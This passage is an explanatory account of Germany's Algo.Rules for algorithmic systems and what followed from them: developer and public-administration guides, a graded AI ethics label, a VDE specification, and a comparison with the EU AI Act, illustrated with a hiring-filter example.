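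The result suggests that a well-written document will not persuade people by itself, and this probably holds for a developer who reads the Algo.Rules once. But the participants made hypothetical decisions, without an employer who expected them to follow the code or colleagues who might challenge them. With 168 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. The Algo.Rules mostly require organisational work, such as keeping records and setting up a complaints procedure, and a test of individual judgement cannot show whether an organisation would do that work.

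In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics*, the media scholar Luke Munn argues that terms such as "fairness" and "privacy" are so contested that they break down into incompatible goals in practice, and that it may be impossible to turn them into product features. Munn also doubts that a technology industry with a toxic culture would want to try.

Fairness is the strongest example for Munn's argument. Suppose a bank's software predicts who will fail to repay a loan, and defaults are more common in one group of customers than in another. The bank might want a given score to mean the same risk in both groups, and it might also want to mistakenly reject the same share of reliable customers in each. Unless the software predicts perfectly, the bank generally cannot achieve both, and a guideline that only tells it to be fair does not help it choose.

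Defenders of guidelines accept the conflict but not Munn's conclusion. A guideline can require the bank to choose a measure of fairness, justify the choice and publish it. It need not specify the technical solution, as long as people can tell whether the bank has met the requirement. Defenders add that AI guidelines are young and that Munn overlooks the more detailed ones. Their reply works better for bank customers, who may be able to switch banks if they dislike the choice, than for people who claim benefits, who cannot choose a different welfare office.

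Because the Algo.Rules are formal criteria, they avoid much of the dispute over what fairness means. They partly handle the loan example as defenders recommend, since rule 3 requires the bank to document the values behind its objectives. But the rule does not require the bank to publish that record, so customers might never learn which kind of fairness it chose.

The rules also vary in how easy they are to check. An inspector could establish whether a company has named a responsible person, documented a system's goals, labelled its decisions and provided a complaints contact. Other requirements are much more a matter of opinion. Rule 1 requires "appropriate-to-scale understanding", and rule 4 requires organisations to guarantee reliability against attacks, which no one can do absolutely. Rule 7 forbids a system from becoming too complex for human oversight but gives no way to measure when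 it has. This is a serious gap, because the drafters' only instruction not to use a system depends on that judgement. Munn's charge of vagueness therefore applies much more to the rules on understanding and control than to those on documentation and complaints.

Many organisations have tried to turn principles into something more practical. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 121 "implementations" of AI principles from 14 countries, including 28 pieces of software, 16 methods for assessing algorithms, 10 training courses and six checklists. The total overstates the progress because half of the collection consists of 26 further guidelines and various laws, standards and governance schemes, all of which Tidjon and Khomh class as more abstract. They still found a lack of effective tools and practical courses, and their count does not measure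 how many people use the tools.

Developers appear to want this help. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules Praxisleitfaden*, a later guide for developers, cites a survey in which 78 percent of respondents wanted practical aids for thinking about the social effects of their work. According to the project website, many earlier catalogues failed because their drafters neglected implementation or their plans for it came to nothing.

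Stix suggests that principles are more likely to influence government policy if their drafters survey the field beforehand, involve many kinds of people and provide tools for implementation. The Algo.Rules team had done the first two by March 2019, through Rohde's study and the consultations, but had not yet produced the tools. The EU's expert group included an assessment list in the guidelines it published a month later, and the Commission then tested the list through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum.

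More recent evidence shows that German companies vary in how concrete they have made their own principles. In *Towards AI Governance in DAX40* (2026), Obermann, Lupp and Wilkens studied 95 public documents, collected in late 2023 and late 2024, from the 40 companies in Germany's main share index. They found no public AI guidelines at 21 companies, although six of these mentioned internal ones. Another eight covered ethical criteria only superficially. The remaining 11, including Merck, explained how they put their principles into practice. Continental, for example, appoints "AI owners" responsible for implementing its guidelines and ensuring compliance.

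These documents record what companies promise, and Obermann and colleagues acknowledge that only examining internal processes could show whether the promises work. The sample also favours companies with the resources to write detailed policies, so smaller firms have probably done less.

The study also gives a rough indication of the Algo.Rules' influence. These companies cite frameworks including the EU expert group's guidelines, the EU AI Act and an IEEE document, but the researchers list no reference to the Algo.Rules. Munich Re, ERGO's parent company, is among the 21 companies without public guidelines, even though ERGO publicised the nine rules in 2021. Companies may use the rules without naming them, but there is little public sign that Germany's largest firms have adopted them.

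## From rules to guides, a label and law, 2020–2026

From 2020 on, the project team supplied the practical instructions the Algo.Rules had lacked. It wrote guides for developers, managers and public officials, and helped design a graded ethics label.

The rules became more precise. For example, a software firm might sell a program that ranks job applicants, which an employer uses to decide whom to interview. Rule 3 requires an impact assessment before anyone uses the program, and Rule 9 lets a rejected applicant demand an explanation and file a complaint.

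### The guide for developers and their managers

Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules* is a 27-page guide by Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic. Its imprint and the project website date it to June 2020, but iRights.Lab's page for the guide, *Algo.Rules*, gives December 2020. The later date is probably a mistake rather than the date of a second edition. The editors listed on that page are those of the project's handbook for public administration, which was published in December, and the handbook's page references to the guide match the June version.

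The guide begins by testing how much a system matters, using two factors from a risk matrix by Krafft and Zweig (2019), how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. Developers ask how many people the system affects, whether a person checks its results, whether people can avoid it without being worse off, and whether anyone can reverse a decision. The application filter raises concerns on most of these points because it may screen thousands of people, an applicant who refuses it probably loses the chance of a job, and a wrongful rejection is hard to undo once the employer has hired someone else.

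Each rule then gets its own list of questions. For rule 3, the software firm defines its goals and the results it wants to avoid, asks whether an algorithm is the right tool, and records the financial incentives behind the goals. It also asks whether anyone has checked the training data, inputs, methods and outputs for discrimination. That question fills a gap in the nine rules, but the guide does not specify which test to use or what result would be unacceptable.

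For rule 9, the firm works out who handles complaints, whether that office should be independent, whether a person re-examines each case, and how to make up for any harm. The guide recommends that consumer groups and anti-discrimination bodies also be able to complain, and suggests looking for similarities between complaints. Comparing complaints is useful for the filter because fifty similar ones might reveal that it disadvantages women, which one rejected woman cannot tell from her own case.

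The guide also changes how strict some rules are. It makes rule 7 easier to check by defining control as the ability to adjust a system and to switch it off. It says developers should settle in advance who decides on a shutdown, which signs would justify one, and what would replace the system. The guide weakens rule 6 by saying that developers of very complex or learning systems should make decisions comprehensible only to an "appropriate extent", which brings the rule closer to the exception for unexplainable systems in Merck's code.

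The developers and managers answer all these questions themselves. An outsider with access to their records could see whether they had checked the training data. But many questions are open-ended, such as what an automated impact test might look like, and for those the outsider could establish only that the team had discussed them. The guide deliberately leaves out a detailed procedure because projects differ so much.

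### The handbook for public administration

Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* came out in December 2020, four months later than planned. It divides a project into 22 steps across planning, development and use, and describes 11 roles. These include the people who commission, build and operate a system, the people it affects, and outside evaluators. Most steps come with a one-page checklist that names who leads the work and who takes part. This is an improvement on the Algo.Rules, which address many groups without dividing the tasks among them.

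If a city government wanted to use the application filter, its planners and coordinators would estimate the impact, and everyone else would contribute. They would list the fundamental rights at stake and decide whether a person must check each result and whether decisions must be reversible. For complaints, the city would name a responsible office, accept anonymous reports, have people review problematic cases and make sure it could correct wrong decisions.

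The handbook also goes further than the developers' guide on outside checks. It advises authorities to commission independent audits and to publish error rates, documentation and, if possible, source code, which would give journalists and researchers material to examine. But authorities may choose which measures to adopt, so a city could skip the audit and still say it had used the handbook.

Three real systems illustrate the steps: a Berlin chatbot called Bobbi, burglary forecasts for the police in North Rhine-Westphalia, and an Austrian program that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. None was a trial of the Algo.Rules, since work on all three began before the rules existed. The handbook says it neither promotes nor judges them.

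The Austrian case is the closest to the application filter. The program used data such as gender, age, citizenship and care duties to sort jobseekers into three groups, and those with middling prospects were to receive the most support. It could have affected about 1.2 million people a year. The employment service consulted its staff, ran several pilots, planned special training and wanted advisers to be able to correct wrong data. Criticism nevertheless halted the program in August 2020. These steps had not resolved whether the state should ration help in this way, and formal criteria do not answer that question.

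### A graded label for AI systems

The foundation and iRights.Lab also joined the AI Ethics Impact Group, which the foundation led with VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. In its framework, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung published in April 2020, the group credits the Algo.Rules project with "essential" findings. It also gives a warning that applies to the rules: standards that cover only procedures may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The group therefore wanted to examine the system itself as well as the process behind it.

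Its method has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. For the application filter, one relevant value is justice. A criterion is a condition for fulfilling the value, for example that the makers have assessed possible sources of bias. An indicator is a question used to check whether they have met the criterion, such as whether anyone has analysed the training data for bias. Observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

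The group admits that the lower levels do not follow logically from the higher ones. Its example is a lake whose phosphate level serves as the measure of water quality. People who drink the water want less phosphate than is good for the fish, so the choice of a target still favours someone.

The label's entry for training data has a similar problem. The best answer requires "demographic parity" and equal odds. In hiring, demographic parity means inviting the same share of applicants from each group. Equal odds means that two applicants who are both suitable, or both unsuitable, have the same chance of an invitation whatever their groups.

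Suppose the filter invites 80 percent of suitable applicants and 10 percent of unsuitable ones, whatever their group. If half the applicants in one group are suitable, it invites 45 percent of that group (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). If 30 percent are suitable in another group, it invites 31 percent (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The filter therefore meets the condition of equal odds but not that of equal shares. When the proportion of suitable applicants differs between groups, a filter can satisfy both conditions only by inviting suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate, which would make it useless. The group described its tables as work in progress, and this entry would have needed revision before anyone could grade a product with it.

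The entries closest to rules 3 and 9 are more workable. For trade-offs, the best grade requires regular impact assessments with outside help, and a single assessment earns a lower grade. For complaints, the best grade goes to systems where anyone can start a review for bias. The grade is lower if people must first prove that the system affected them, which a rejected applicant may be unable to do. Another indicator is whether the organisation has publicly announced an ombudsperson, which an outsider could check in minutes.

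Each value then gets a grade from A (best) to G (worst), based on its results. The group considered averaging the results but preferred minimum requirements. Averaging would let the software firm make up for a missing complaints procedure with excellent documentation, whereas under minimum requirements the missing procedure keeps the grade down. The drawback is that the firm gains nothing by improving one indicator while another holds the grade back.

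Because the letters do not show whether an employer should use the filter, the group also proposed five classes, based on the risk matrix that the developers' guide draws on too. Class 0 needs no ethical review, and in class 4 nobody should use an algorithmic system. Regulators or buyers would set the grades required for the classes in between. The group left open who would award the grades, and suggested that companies could use the label voluntarily or regulators could demand it. In its summary, the Bertelsmann Stiftung acknowledged that all these proposals still had to be proven in practice.

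### From the label to a VDE specification

VDE developed the idea further. The project's head, Sebastian Hallensleben, said the team was using the energy label for household appliances as its model (VDE, 2022). On 25 April 2022, the association published Hauschke and Hildebrandt's (2022) specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. It has five values instead of six because it includes environmental sustainability under fairness.

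The specification is much more detailed than the 2020 paper. To get an A for documenting where its data came from, the software firm needs structured datasheets that state who collected the data and how they collected and handled it. Missing details lower the grade, and a G means there is no documentation. A buyer who received the datasheets could verify the grade.

The drafting was less open than that of the Algo.Rules. The group included people from Bosch, BASF, Siemens, SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd, several universities and iRights.Lab, but no trade union or anti-discrimination body. VDE did not publish a draft beforehand, and its procedure does not require all interested parties to take part. In the case of hiring software, this left out representatives of rejected applicants.

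Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grades, so a product with a G for fairness can still have an accurate label. They wanted the specification to fit the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, and to help companies show that they complied with it. However, a VDE specification is not a harmonised European standard, so companies that follow it are not presumed to comply with the Act's requirements.

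The specification remains available. The OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label* describes it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and VDE still presents version 1.0 on its website. Neither source shows that a company has put the label on a product.

### What the AI Act makes compulsory

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, and its list of these includes software that analyses and filters job applications. In that case, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

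The table compares the nine rules with the Act as adopted in 2024. The similarities do not show that the rules influenced the law.

| Rule | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strengthen competency | Providers and deployers take steps to ensure AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | The rule also calls for exchange with outsiders |
| 2. Define responsibilities | Providers and deployers have separate duties (Articles 16 and 26) | The rule lets organisations divide the duties themselves |
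| 3. Document goals and anticipated impact | Risk management, technical documentation and, for some deployers, a fundamental rights impact assessment (Articles 9, 11 and 27) | The rule requires an impact assessment for every socially relevant system |
| 4. Guarantee security | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The Act adds accuracy |
| 5. Provide labeling | Deployers tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them (Article 26); people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot (Article 50) | The rule is not limited to high-risk systems and chatbots |
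| 6. Ensure intelligibility | Instructions for deployers and explanations for affected people (Articles 13 and 86) | The rule requires information for the general public |
| 7. Safeguard manageability | People can oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14) | The Act sets no general limit on complexity |
| 8. Monitor impact | Deployers and providers monitor the system in use (Articles 26 and 72) | The Act gives authorities access to documents |
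| 9. Establish complaint mechanisms | People can complain to an authority (Article 85) | The rule requires the organisation itself to accept complaints |

Under the Act's 2024 text, the literacy duty applied from 2 February 2025, and most other duties, including those for hiring software, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring software. It also proposed replacing companies' literacy duty with a task for governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Employers can find which duties already bind them in the Act's current amended text.

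The Act gives most of the work under rule 3 to the software firm. The firm must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine its data for bias and prepare technical documentation before it sells the filter. The Act is stricter than rule 3 about discrimination. But the firm itself assesses whether its hiring software complies, and an outside authority usually looks at the documents only later, if at all.

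The employer's duties depend on what kind of organization it is. A city government must assess the filter's impact on fundamental rights before using it for the first time, and report the results to the supervisory authority. The assessment must cover the city's arrangements for complaints. Most private employers have no such duty for hiring software, although the General Data Protection Regulation may require them to assess the risks to applicants' data and rights.

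For rule 9, the Act requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the filter. Applicants significantly affected by a decision can then ask for the main elements of the decision and the filter's role in it. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the supervisory authority, which can investigate, and breaches of many duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. This supplies much of the enforcement that the Algo.Rules lack. The Act does not give applicants a general right to have the employer reconsider a rejection, but data protection law gives them a right to human intervention if the decision was fully automated.

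The Algo.Rules still cover cases that the Act misses. A filter hand-coded to reject every applicant without a university degree would generally not count as AI under the Act. The nine rules apply to it, and it can harm applicants just as much as an AI system can.

### Adoption and upkeep

There is more evidence that people noticed the project than that anyone used the rules. The Algo.Rules website offers them in German, English and Russian. The EDPB, the public body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, cites the label rather than the rules. Its report *AI auditing proposal for algo scores* (2024), available on its website, lists the label as an existing initiative but dates it to 2019, a year too early.

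Named users of the guides are harder to find. In ERGO's *Why an AI needs rules* (2021), Julia Gundlach of the Bertelsmann Stiftung says companies should ideally use the guides' questions to develop their own principles and procedures, but the article does not name a company that had done so.

Although the drafters called the rules "dynamic", all nine have the same wording in the guide of June 2020 and the handbook of December 2020. In September 2025, the Algo.Rules website still described the handbook as due by August 2020. This suggests that regular upkeep had ended years before, though a later revision of the rules is possible.

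The guides' effect is also uncertain. Both explain how the team consulted practitioners, but neither reports results from an organisation that had used the finished checklists. A useful evaluation would follow several employers before and after they adopted the guide, and check whether they found more biased results, corrected more wrong rejections or abandoned a system they would otherwise have used.
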